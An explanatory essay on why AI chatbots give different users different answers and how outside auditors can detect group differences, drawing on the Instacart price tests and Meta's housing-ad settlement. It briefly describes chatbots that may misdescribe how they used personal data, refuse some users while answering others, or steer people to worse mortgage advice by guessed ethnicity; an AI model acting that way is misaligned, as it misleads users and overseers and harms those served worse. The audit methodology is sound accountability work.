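# Making differences in AI answers between users visible as a means of accountability

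## Why the same question gets different answers

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude often give different people different answers to the same question. These differences, whatever their cause, are called response variation. Some come from personalization, in which the system automatically adjusts an answer to what it knows or infers about the user. The rest come from chance and from companies' decisions about their products. Because chatbot conversations are private, users normally don't see the answers other people receive. It is an open question in AI governance whether developers, outside auditors or users should be able to compare them. The question affects many people. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally.

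### From the typed question to the answer

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post of June 2026, shows two ChatGPT answers to an identically worded request for help planning a July work trip to Singapore with a few free days at the end. One sends the traveller to a hall of street-food stalls on the first evening and to Chinatown and Little India on the second day, and offers the beaches of Sentosa as an option for the third. The other is built around a day of bird parks and a night safari, advises against Sentosa, and recommends a restaurant with reservations over the food stalls for the first night. The answers differ because of memory, a chatbot feature that stores facts or past conversations about a user and uses them in later answers. For the safari itinerary, ChatGPT drew on notes about wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and a dislike of cramped seating.

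OpenAI chose the pair to demonstrate memory. In ordinary use, several other things can also make answers differ, and most of them never appear on the screen.

The model at the centre of a chatbot does not receive the typed words alone. The company's software first assembles a longer text, the prompt. It usually opens with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company, and goes on to whatever the software adds about the user. Then comes the question, and if the software runs a web search, the results go in too. The model calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again until the answer is complete. In symbols, the answer *a* is a draw from a probability distribution

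*P*(*a* | *m*, *s*, *u*, *w*, *q*),

where *m* is the model, *s* the system prompt, *u* the text about the user, *w* the material from the web and *q* the question. Two people who ask the same thing share *q*. Nothing guarantees that they share the rest.

Sampling randomness is the variation that remains when the same user repeats the same question under the same conditions. A different choice of one token can have large effects, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. For example, an itinerary that happens to start in Chinatown will have different remaining days from one that starts at Marina Bay. Metaxa and Engler note that randomness alone can significantly change which speech a model classifies as toxic.

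The model that answers a question depends on the date, the user's subscription and sometimes the message. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported that GPT-6 was on its way to everyone, but an OpenAI help page that lists GPT-6 Sol for paying users still has the free tier and the Go plan on Luna. A student on the free tier and a consultant with a Pro subscription can therefore ask about Singapore on the same evening and reach different models. Two people on the same plan can too, because new models arrive in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes GPT-6.2 as available in ordinary chats "as it rolls out".

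Answers can also differ because of routing, the automatic choice of a model for a particular message. ChatGPT can still switch models by itself for safety reasons. Under OpenAI's mid-2026 limits, a Plus subscriber who had sent 160 messages within three hours got a smaller version of the model until the limit reset, so the same person could get a weaker answer at noon than at 9 a.m.

The company also controls the software around the model. Metaxa and Engler write that companies disclose changes to system prompts inconsistently, and that unannounced adjustments to the model are always possible. Guardrails, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, can alter or refuse a prompt, so two services that advertise the same model may behave differently. Companies also run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product, usually without their knowledge. Published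 rules do not always accurately describe who can use a feature. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, tried a feature that Google officially limits to paying adults in the United States and found that it worked on a free account abroad.

An AI's answer can depend on the user's location and language. In May 2025 the programmer Simon Willison got ChatGPT to print the background information it held for his account. *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) reports that this included the country, the local hour, the type of phone and the subscription plan. Asking a question in another language also changes the input, and can change the substance of the reply. Web results vary with the date and the search terms, which can be personalized. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the chatbot may use a stored location or diet to word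 a restaurant search. Two users can therefore receive different answers partly because the software looked up different things for them.

### How memory becomes part of the question

To provide memory, the software writes notes about the user, or a summary of past chats, and keeps them with the account. When a new chat begins, or when the notes seem relevant to a message, the software copies some of that text into the prompt. The model processes it along with the question, so memory does not require a separate model for each user. The two travellers' requests look identical to them, but the model receives different inputs. One model call contains a request for a Singapore itinerary, and the other contains the same request plus a paragraph about bird photography and air conditioning.

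The added text can influence answers even when it has no obvious relevance to them. Willison uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting picture included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where Willison lives, which the request had not mentioned. Willison also had to restart an experiment in which the model was asked to guess where a photograph was taken, after realizing that it could get the town from past chats.

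That 2025 version added a summary of earlier conversations to every new chat. Willison later contrasted this with Claude, which looked up past chats through a tool, a function the model can call while it works. The difference is now less clear. OpenAI runs a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads past chats and keeps a summary of them up to date. The context can also include custom instructions (directions the user writes for all chats), files and connected apps such as Gmail, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context only when it is likely to improve a response. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) reports on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from eighty people. The system had created 96 percent of them without an explicit instruction. The study covered the older GPT-4o model, so the share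 today may differ.

Claude stores memory as separate topics while the user chats, and a change made in one conversation is available in the next. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual users, free or paying, and off by default for organizations. Searching past chats requires a paid plan, and each search appears as a step in the conversation. Claude does not store information about health, religion, politics or similar subjects unless the user turns that on.

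Gemini can draw on much more material, because Google also runs the user's email, photo library, search history and YouTube account. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that the model can take in a million tokens at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore selects and condenses what seems relevant to the question, a technique Google calls context packing. The selection can go wrong. Someone who asks what socks to buy may hear only about running socks because they have a marathon coming up, and someone who bought concert tickets for a brother may get suggestions for heavy metal. In both cases the system has inferred an attribute, correctly or not, from something the user did for another purpose.

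Personalization features are also not available to everyone. As of August 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page listed the feature as unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, and to anyone under 18. An adult in Toronto could get an answer that drew on their email and past searches, while an adult in Paris could not.

### Chance, product rules and adaptation

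The causes fall into three kinds. The first is chance, which includes sampling randomness and accidents of timing, such as a web page that changed between two searches. The second is the rules a company deliberately builds into its product, which determine which model each tier gets, what the system prompt contains, and which countries and ages a feature excludes. The third is adaptation to the person, based on what enters through *u*: custom instructions, memory, connected apps, and the traits that a system infers from them.

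These causes overlap. An A/B test is a deliberate rule that assigns people at random. Location can trigger a rule, as with Google's excluded countries, or help find a nearby restaurant. Product rules also determine how much an AI adapts to each user. For example, two Claude users may have discussed their religion at equal length, but Claude will keep it in memory only for the one who changed a default setting.

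A user who sees only the question *q* and the answer *a* cannot tell what caused the answer. Advice to skip Sentosa might reflect a stored note that the user dislikes crowds. The same advice could equally come from a different model, a revised system prompt or a random draw that would have gone the other way a minute later.

ChatGPT and Gemini offer clues about how they personalized an answer. ChatGPT can list personal sources beneath a response, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. Gemini can show a "Your saved info" label, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says the label sometimes appears by mistake. 9to5Google (2026) reported that users can also ask Gemini whether it drew on past chats. That reply is also generated, however, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* cautions that chatbots may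 misdescribe what they did with a user's request about personal data.

Users can't quickly find out why answers differ by experimenting, either. Google lets users regenerate a Gemini response without personalization, but this removes the personal context and generates a new random sample at the same time, so either could cause a changed answer. In ChatGPT, turning memory off does not stop what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context, which it confines to rare, high-risk situations.

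### Who can see the differences today

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. For chatbot answers, the actor is the developer, the company that builds and runs the system. Developers, auditors and users might all look at how answers vary, but at present they see very different things.

Developers can see the most about why answers differ, because they choose the model, write the system prompt, assign people to experiments, and run the servers that assemble the text the model uses for each answer. A developer that keeps the necessary records can reconstruct why two answers differed, or run the same question again without the memory text. These records can be incomplete because users delete chats and retention periods end. They also aren't automatically organized by the groups that an outsider might want to compare.

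Auditors from outside the company, such as academic researchers, journalists and civil society organizations, mostly work by sending questions to an AI system and recording the answers. Metaxa and Engler run one such project, AI Watchman, which sends AI models the same queries on hundreds of social topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, AI Watchman recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. The researchers could not establish the cause, and nobody can go back to collect answers that were not recorded at the time.

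Personal context is even harder for outsiders to examine. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen points out that safety tests usually assess a model in isolation, although a personalized assistant's behaviour depends on both the model and the information it has accumulated about the user. An auditor who opens a new account can question the model, but without the years of chats that a long-time user's assistant can draw on.

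Users can see their own answers and a growing part of what their chatbot has stored about them. The Gemini feature that Keverenge tested sorts remembered details into categories such as work and relationships, and lets the user correct them. ChatGPT has a comparable summary, which OpenAI describes as a high-level view that may leave things out. Neither page shows what another person received. Two users can compare answers by sending each other links to their conversations, but a shared ChatGPT link leaves out the list of memory sources, which are the chats and notes that helped shape the answer.

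## Why being able to compare answers matters for accountability

A chatbot user can judge whether an answer is clear or plausible, but not whether someone else got a better one. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues described the same problem in online advertising in their 2021 paper *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. By epistemic fragmentation they mean that each person sees only what a system has chosen for them and cannot compare it with what others see. Parts of their argument need changing before it fits chatbots.

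### The argument from targeted advertising

The argument starts from the claim that some harms are visible only when people compare what they were shown. Milano and colleagues classify advertising harms by whether the problem is the content or who receives it, and by whether the harm comes from showing something or leaving it out. A false claim about a product is a problem of content, and anyone who sees the ad can object to it. People can also be harmed when an emergency health notice doesn't reach them. Gambling ads may be tolerable in general but exploitative when a platform aims them at the poor. A job seeker who never sees ads for nearby jobs is also harmed, but has nothing on the screen to complain about and would learn of the omission only from someone who saw the ads.

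Isolated people cannot make that comparison. All readers of a printed newspaper see the same ads and know that others see them too. Complaints about newspaper ads have mostly come from people the ads were unlikely to fool. For example, a financial adviser could report an ad for a fraudulent tax service, and a teacher could report a fashion ad that played on teenagers' worries about their bodies. Online, the adviser and the teacher may never see those ads, so they can't complain on anyone's behalf. This isolation differs from a filter bubble, which narrows the range of views a person encounters. Someone might see a wide variety of ads and still not know what anyone else sees.

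Milano and colleagues argue that the usual remedies, informing consumers and having a central body monitor the ads, don't fix the problem. Informing consumers means telling people why they see an ad and giving them some control over their data, but an explanation of one person's ads doesn't cover the ads other people got. Targeting can also select the people least likely to object, as when a platform shows a car ad built on a sexist stereotype only to people who share the stereotype.

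The UK's Advertising Standards Authority has monitored ads centrally, using avatars posing as children to see which ads a child would get. Such a monitor has to know in advance which groups to watch. To detect omissions, it would need a representative record of a platform's ads sorted by audience, which raises privacy problems and requires sensitive data about the audience. Central monitoring is also expensive, and it leaves the platform and the regulator to define harm, although public ideas of what is harmful change over time.

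The case against central monitoring is the weakest part of the argument. Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, discuss two well-known cases of algorithmic bias. An American health-care algorithm gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients, and Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs to users whose gender setting was female. In both cases scientists discovered the disparity, which the patients and job seekers had not noticed. This is good evidence that isolated people cannot see such harms, but it also shows that a few experts with the right data can find them without the public's help.

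Experts tend to look for harms that already have a name. Milano and Prunkl give the example of Carmita Wood, who was sexually harassed before there was a term for it. Wood could make sense of the experience only after talking to Lin Farley of Cornell University, whose students had compared similar experiences in a seminar and coined the term. People who use personalized systems alone have fewer chances to discover that they share a problem. If a chatbot treated some users badly, but the pattern didn't match a familiar category such as race or gender, a routine statistical check could miss it.

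Milano and colleagues propose a "civic model", in which consumers and civil society groups would get access to parts of what other people see and to the workings of the monitoring body, while an independent regulator would still write and enforce the rules. They suggest four ways to make this possible. Regulators could make targeting coarser or noisier, so that some people outside the target group see each ad. They could cap the share of ads that a platform may target, or ban targeting altogether. Or they could use technology to rebuild a shared public view, for example by paying a representative sample of people to install a browser that records their ads, or by requiring companies to publish statistics on how outcomes differ between groups. Milano and colleagues think none of these would be enough alone.

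### From ads to answers

Milano and colleagues write that fragmentation also arises wherever online systems filter and personalize information. Chatbots isolate their users even more than ads do. A platform may show the same ad to thousands of people, and any of them can pass it on. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so perhaps nobody else has received the same text. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, which makes omissions hard to notice. For example, a tenant who asks what help is available with the rent and hears about two programmes cannot tell that there is a third.

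The analogy with advertising is weaker in other ways. An advertiser pays to reach people who did not ask for the ad, whereas a chatbot user has their own purpose and can ask a follow-up question, rephrase the request or try another chatbot. Two users' answers may differ only to serve the person who asked, so a difference between them is less suspicious than a difference between two people's ads.

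Many users want adapted answers. A vegetarian who asks for restaurants has no use for a list of steakhouses, and comparing the vegetarian's list with a meat eater's would reveal nothing of interest. But wanting adapted answers does not settle whether the adaptation should be invisible. Satisfaction is also poor evidence that the adaptation is harmless, because satisfied users, like the people who agreed with the car ad, have not seen the alternative.

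Whether people want a service to treat users differently also depends on what differs. *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,240 American adults about Instacart, a grocery-ordering app. Among those who had used it in the previous year, 72 percent did not want the company to charge users different prices for any reason.

Privacy matters more for chatbots than for ads. Milano and Prunkl concede that fragmentation is sometimes welcome, because anonymity lets people explore ideas without fear of the consequences. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces, and most of them would not give up that privacy to read a stranger's conversations. A civic model for chatbots would therefore have to rely mainly on patterns across many users. The relevant pattern would be a group difference, meaning that the answers two groups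 receive differ by more than chance explains.

Of the four proposals, rebuilding a shared view is also the easiest to apply to chatbots. The equivalent of a ban on targeting would be to switch off memory for everyone, which would remove useful adaptation as well as harmful adaptation.

### The Instacart comparison

In September 2025, three American organizations, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the consumer group Consumer Reports and the journalism organization More Perfect Union, arranged a price comparison that shoppers cannot make alone. They recruited 437 volunteers for five tests on Instacart, each at one Safeway or Target store. Four tests took place over hour-long video calls and the fifth in a conference room in Washington, D.C. In each test, everyone put the same 18 to 20 items in their cart at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices without buying anything.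 Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the team analysed 193 of them.

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74 percent of the items. For those items, the highest and lowest prices differed by 13 percent on average, and the largest gap was 23 percent. A dozen eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for an identical basket varied by about 7 percent on average. Groundwork Collaborative calculated from this that the differences could cost a household of four $1,200 a year, but that assumes the household keeps getting the higher prices.

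No shopper could have discovered the price tests alone, because $4.79 is an ordinary price for a dozen eggs. Instacart told retailers on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". The company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

Instacart ended its pricing tests thirteen days after the investigators published their findings on December 9, 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, a senator announced a bill against individualized prices on the day of publication. At least twelve members of Congress wrote to Instacart or to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On December 22, Instacart announced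 that two families shopping for the same items at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Stores can still charge different prices at different locations, and brands can still offer promotions and discounts.

The volunteers had exposed a difference, but not its cause. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal or demographic data. The investigators checked this as far as they could by comparing average prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart. They then used regression models, which estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically meaningful.

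That result fits Instacart's account but does not prove it. The analysis averaged fewer than forty shoppers per store, a small sample for detecting a modest effect. The volunteers did not represent the US population, and the team had not collected shopping histories in the Safeway tests. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) adds that the patents of Instacart and its pricing subsidiary, Eversight, describe grouping customers by purchase history, age, gender and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. A patent is evidence of what a company has considered, but only Instacart's records could show how it assigned people to prices in September 2025.

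In October 2026, ten months after publication, the FTC ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs, tools and procedures they use to set prices. Volunteers could show that prices varied, but they had no legal power to make a company explain why. Each company has 45 days from receiving its order to respond, and James notes that the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the orders. The orders are part of a market study, and the FTC has not announced any finding that the companies' pricing is illegal.

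Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that transparency in general can be disconnected from power, so that people see what a system does and still cannot change it. The Instacart case partly supports this objection. Publishing the comparison worked quickly because customers could shop elsewhere, food prices were already a political issue, the FTC had a law to apply, and an 80-cent difference in the price of eggs needs no interpretation. An audit showing that a chatbot gives older people vaguer medical answers might have none of these advantages. But the same legislators and regulators had done nothing about Instacart's price tests in the two years before the comparison gave them something specific to act on.

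What people get to see also matters. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires companies to tell shoppers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Groundwork Collaborative points out that companies don't have to identify the data in the notice or say whether it raised or lowered the price. A shopper who reads the notice still doesn't know what anyone else would pay.

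### Facebook's housing ads

In the case of Facebook's housing ads, outside comparisons led to a court-supervised remedy. An advertiser can choose an audience with equal numbers of men and women, but Facebook's software selects which of them see the ad. Researchers led by Ali and Sapiezynski isolated the effect of that selection by running pairs of ads with the same targeting, so any difference in who saw the two ads had to come from the platform. The audiences differed by gender and race. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, credit this research, along with journalism and civil rights audits, with showing that change was needed.

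In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days. It paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the act at the time, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. The system measures who has seen an ad and changes the bids Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf, so that the ad appears more often to groups that have seen too little of it. Meta does not ask users for their race. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) explains that the company estimates race from surnames, places of residence and census statistics.

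The settlement defines variance as

*V* = ½ ∑ |*E*(*g*) − *D*(*g*)|,

where the sum runs over the groups *g*. An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. *D*(*g*) is group *g*'s share of the impressions of this particular ad. *E*(*g*) is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience received in the past thirty days. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions, but 40 percent of an ad's impressions go to men and 60 percent to women, then *V* = ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to remove the gap. For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance by gender at or below 10 percent in 91.7 percent of cases, and the variance by estimated race in 81 percent.

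A platform can meet these targets without treating people equally. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) gives the example of an ad that appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Its variance is zero, although far more men have seen it. The targets also give every ad the same weight, whatever its size. Using a sample of 32,867 political ads as a stand-in for housing ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that a platform could leave out 78.9 percent of all impressions by exempting the largest 19 percent of ads. They do not allege that Meta did this.

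To test the system, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad with and without it in each of 36 pairs. The ads were for things such as hair products and golf, and the researchers switched the system on by declaring an ad to be about housing. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. This success is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not see Meta's baseline *E*(*g*) and estimated it from the ads that ran with the system on, assuming that the system worked. Their results on reach and cost do not depend on that assumption. On average, ads with the system on reached 9.82 percent fewer people, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02 percent more.

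In four of the six pairs for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. This is called levelling down, or achieving equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. It supports another objection to comparing AI answers, that visible differences create pressure for uniform answers. The easiest way for a chatbot company to remove an embarrassing difference is to give everyone the worse answer. For example, if a chatbot answered a question about abortion for some users and refused others, the company could close the gap by having it refuse everyone.

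Reporting only the gap between two groups rewards levelling down, where the gap closes because the better-served group gets worse results. Also reporting how well each group fares would reveal this. Imana and colleagues recommend also requiring that the total number of impressions not fall. They also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. For chatbots, the equivalent would be to publish how often each group gets a correct and complete answer, as well as how much the groups differ.

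Oversight of Meta's system was limited. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked Meta's compliance every four months, but Meta paid for the reviews and supplied the figures. Guidehouse could confirm that Meta's calculations were correct, but it had no access to the company's internal data and ran no test ads. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which no court had set targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44 percent of its impressions went to Black users. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent without the system.

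In January 2023 the Justice Department announced that court oversight would continue through June 27, 2026. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews. As of July 2026, the copy of Austin's announcement on Meta's site had no update after December 2023. Neither page records whether Meta kept the system running after the oversight period ended, or to what standard.

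### Which differences need justifying

Most differences between chatbot answers are harmless, and it would be impractical for a company to explain every one. The FTC has faced a similar problem with prices. In August 2026 it proposed a policy based on what consumers expect. As the House Oversight Committee (2026) summarizes it, a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it bases a price on personal data without clearly disclosing this, when consumers reasonably expect that it doesn't. The law firm Willkie (2026) lists some of the agency's examples of troubling conduct, including a delivery company that charges more when data suggest that a customer cannot easily leave home, and a hotel that raises its rate for someone travelling to a funeral.

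Expectations are a weaker guide for chatbots because people have had little time to form any, and companies can change them by making personalization normal. A more useful test is that a difference needs justifying if it changes what a person can learn or do and the trait that caused it looks irrelevant to the question. The developer may still have a good justification, and is usually the only one with the records to show it.

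Whether people can register to vote on election day depends on which US state they live in, so a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would be wrong for many of them. But if two people in the same county ask about the same election and get different registration deadlines, at least one of them has been misinformed, because their interests and personalities don't affect the deadline.

Differences in tone rarely need a justification. One user may like jokes and another short sentences, and neither loses anything if the content is the same. A change of style is a problem when it also removes content. For example, a chatbot might infer from someone's spelling that they need simple language, and drop the warning about side effects from a medical answer to simplify it. To find such cases, an auditor has to compare the facts and options in the answers instead of their wording.

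Political slant is harder to notice when people see only their own answers. Suppose two people ask whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, and a chatbot infers their politics and emphasizes the studies each would like. The difference needs justifying, because their politics don't affect what the research found. But each may find their own answer balanced and so have no reason to complain. The difference would not need the same justification if one of them had asked for the best case against raising the minimum wage, because they would have asked different questions.

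People who are refused an answer can see the refusal, but they cannot tell whether others got an answer. Some unequal refusals are easy to defend, such as refusing to tell a thirteen-year-old, but not an adult, how to mix a strong cocktail. They are easier to defend if the company published the rule in advance and applies it to everyone it covers. They are much harder to defend if the chatbot refuses people because of a guess about their religion or nationality, since those people may be unaware of the guess and unable to correct it.

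Credit and housing advice needs the closest attention, because a poor answer can lead someone to lose a home or a lot of money. Two people with the same income, savings and debts might ask a chatbot how to get a mortgage. It might tell one about ordinary bank loans and the other mainly about expensive lenders for people with bad credit, because it has guessed the second person's ethnicity from their name. Either answer could look helpful to someone who hadn't seen the other.

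Even for housing advice, a list of forbidden traits would not be enough. The Fair Housing Act protects people from discrimination because of disability, but a wheelchair user who asks for flats without stairs wants the chatbot to take disability into account. Income is plainly relevant to what someone can afford, but average incomes differ between racial groups, so advice that depends only on income will still differ by race on average. A developer who attributes such a gap to income should be able to show that people with the same income get equally good advice, whatever their race.

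## How to tell a group difference from chance

Two people who compare their chatbot answers will almost always find a difference. Hundreds of volunteers ran 2,961 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search for the research firm SparkToro. Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI search had less than a 1-in-100 chance of giving the same list of brands twice for the same prompt. A mismatch between two answers is therefore no evidence that a chatbot treats two people differently. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) recommends comparing distributions of answers, because each answer is one random draw. An auditor looking for a group difference therefore has to compare the distributions of answers that each group receives.

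Suppose men and women ask a chatbot which credit card to get, and it suggests a card with a high annual fee to 30 percent of the men and 22 percent of the women. How strongly that gap suggests a real difference depends on how many people asked, how the auditor read the answers and how many other gaps the auditor looked for.

### Variation within and between users

The men's 30 percent could come about in different ways. The chatbot might have a 30 percent chance of suggesting the card to each man in every repetition. Or it might always suggest the card to 30 percent of men, perhaps those whose stored memories mention frequent travel, and never to the rest.

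The law of total variance separates these possibilities. Let *Y* be 1 if an answer suggests the card and 0 if it doesn't, and let *U* be the user. Then

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *U*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *U*]).

E[Var(*Y* | *U*)] is the within-user part, *W*, which comes from sampling randomness. Var(E[*Y* | *U*]) is the between-user part, *B*, which measures how much people's long-run averages differ. The total variance for the men is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 in either scenario. It is all within users if every man has the same probability of getting the card, and all between users if some men always get it and the others never do.

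If every man has a 30 percent chance of getting the card, 42 percent of men (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) would get it in exactly one of two answers. If 30 percent of men always get it and the rest never do, no one would. Two answers per man can therefore distinguish these scenarios, but one answer cannot, because 30 percent of men would get the card in either scenario.

One answer per user is still enough to compare the averages of two groups, though more answers per user make the comparison more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of test scores in the same way, with questions in place of users. If *n* users each get *K* answers, the variance of the group's average is (*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*, so extra answers per user shrink only the within-user part, while extra users shrink both parts. In Miller's example, *W* is twice *B*. Two answers per user then cut the variance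 by a third compared with one, six cut it by five ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated answers from the same person also don't count as answers from new people. An auditor who collects five answers from each of 200 men has 1,000 answers, but in the always-or-never scenario the 800 repeats add no information. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping on one reading test made the standard error, the typical size of chance fluctuations in an average, look about a third of its true size.

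The number of repetitions needed to measure one user's average depends on the ratio of *W* to *B*. With *K* repetitions, the reliability of the measurement is *B*/(*B* + *W*/*K*), which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models answered 497 prompts five times each. A model's particular strength or weakness varied from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.54, and the quality of its answers varied about as much between repetitions (0.56). A single answer therefore measured that strength or weakness with a reliability of only 0.48. By the formula, five answers would raise it to 0.82.

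That ratio does not carry over to other questions. In *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), one or two runs gave a reliability of 0.8 across 250 different questions about brands, but five runs gave 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts. Żatuchin, whose company sells a product that uses the method, recommended fixed numbers of runs in an earlier version but withdrew them because they came from synthetic data. The corrected version recommends estimating both variances in a pilot and then using *K* = 4*W*/*B* runs, which gives a reliability of 0.8. The 15 to 25 repetitions advised for monitoring are therefore only a starting point.

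### From free text to countable features

Everyone in the comparison should ask the question in the same words, in a new chat and over the same period. If most of the men asked in October and most of the women in November, a model update in between would look like a gender difference. Using a single wording also limits the result to that wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording as a separate source of variance, which shrinks only when researchers average over several phrasings of the same question.

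Auditors who query a model directly can often lower its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. Miller advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes what the auditor is measuring. For example, a model choosing between a premium card and a basic one at a temperature of zero always picks the more probable option. If its probabilities of choosing the premium card were 30 and 22 percent for two groups of users, both would become zero and the gap would disappear. Probabilities of 51 and 49 percent would become 100 and zero.

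The auditor then reduces each answer to features that can be counted or scored:

- For recommendations, the feature can be the list of items named, once the auditor has merged different names for the same thing.
- A refusal is a yes-or-no feature, but often a rare one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, found refusal rates of 1.2 to 3.9 percent across the models they tested. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 2 percent from one of 3 percent takes about 3,800 people per group.
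- A factual score can be the share of points on a checklist that an answer gets right. For a mortgage question, the list might include ordinary bank loans, fees and the size of the deposit.
- Slant needs a rating of which side an answer favours, and so depends most on judgement.

### Errors the grader adds

Few auditors can read thousands of answers, so they often have a language model extract or score these features. Its mistakes can change the result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the relation between the true rate *θ* and the measured rate *r*:

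*r* = *θq*₁ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *q*₀).

In the credit-card case, *q*₁ (the sensitivity) is the probability that the grader marks a premium card as present when the answer suggests one, and *q*₀ (the specificity) is the probability that the grader marks it as absent when the answer doesn't suggest one. If both are 0.9, the measured rate rises from 30 to 34 percent for men and from 22 to 27.6 percent for women, so the gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to 6.4.

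A grader whose error rates differ between the two groups can even reverse the gap. The women's answers might more often mention a premium card in order to advise against it, and the grader might mistake some of these warnings for suggestions. If that lowers the specificity to 0.8 for the women alone, their measured rate rises to 35.4 percent, above the men's 34. Fiedler studied comparisons between models, where the algebra is the same. In one real case on exam questions, correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates produced a high-confidence result in the wrong direction.

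To correct for this, the auditor has people label a sample of the answers, estimates *q*₁ and *q*₀ from it, and solves the equation for *θ*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the margin of error should also reflect the limited size of the human-labelled sample. To compare groups, the auditor needs such a sample from each group, and the grader should not see which group an answer came from.

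These errors matter most for features such as slant. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 language models label texts for 37 social science tasks and checked whether the labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses, usually by missing a real effect. The risk was about 5 percent for detecting humour but above 65 percent for classifying ideology with some models. Newer models probably do better, since the risk fell as models became more capable. But a dishonest or careless auditor could still get a false result by choosing among models and prompts, which let the researchers produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses that had no real effect.

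Assigning people to the wrong group has a similar effect. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) examines software that guesses people's demographic group from their names, and explains that such errors pull the averages of two groups together. If a tenth of the people in each group really belonged to the other, the 8-point gap would again shrink to 6.4. With more than two groups, the errors can make a gap look larger or smaller.

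### Comparing two distributions

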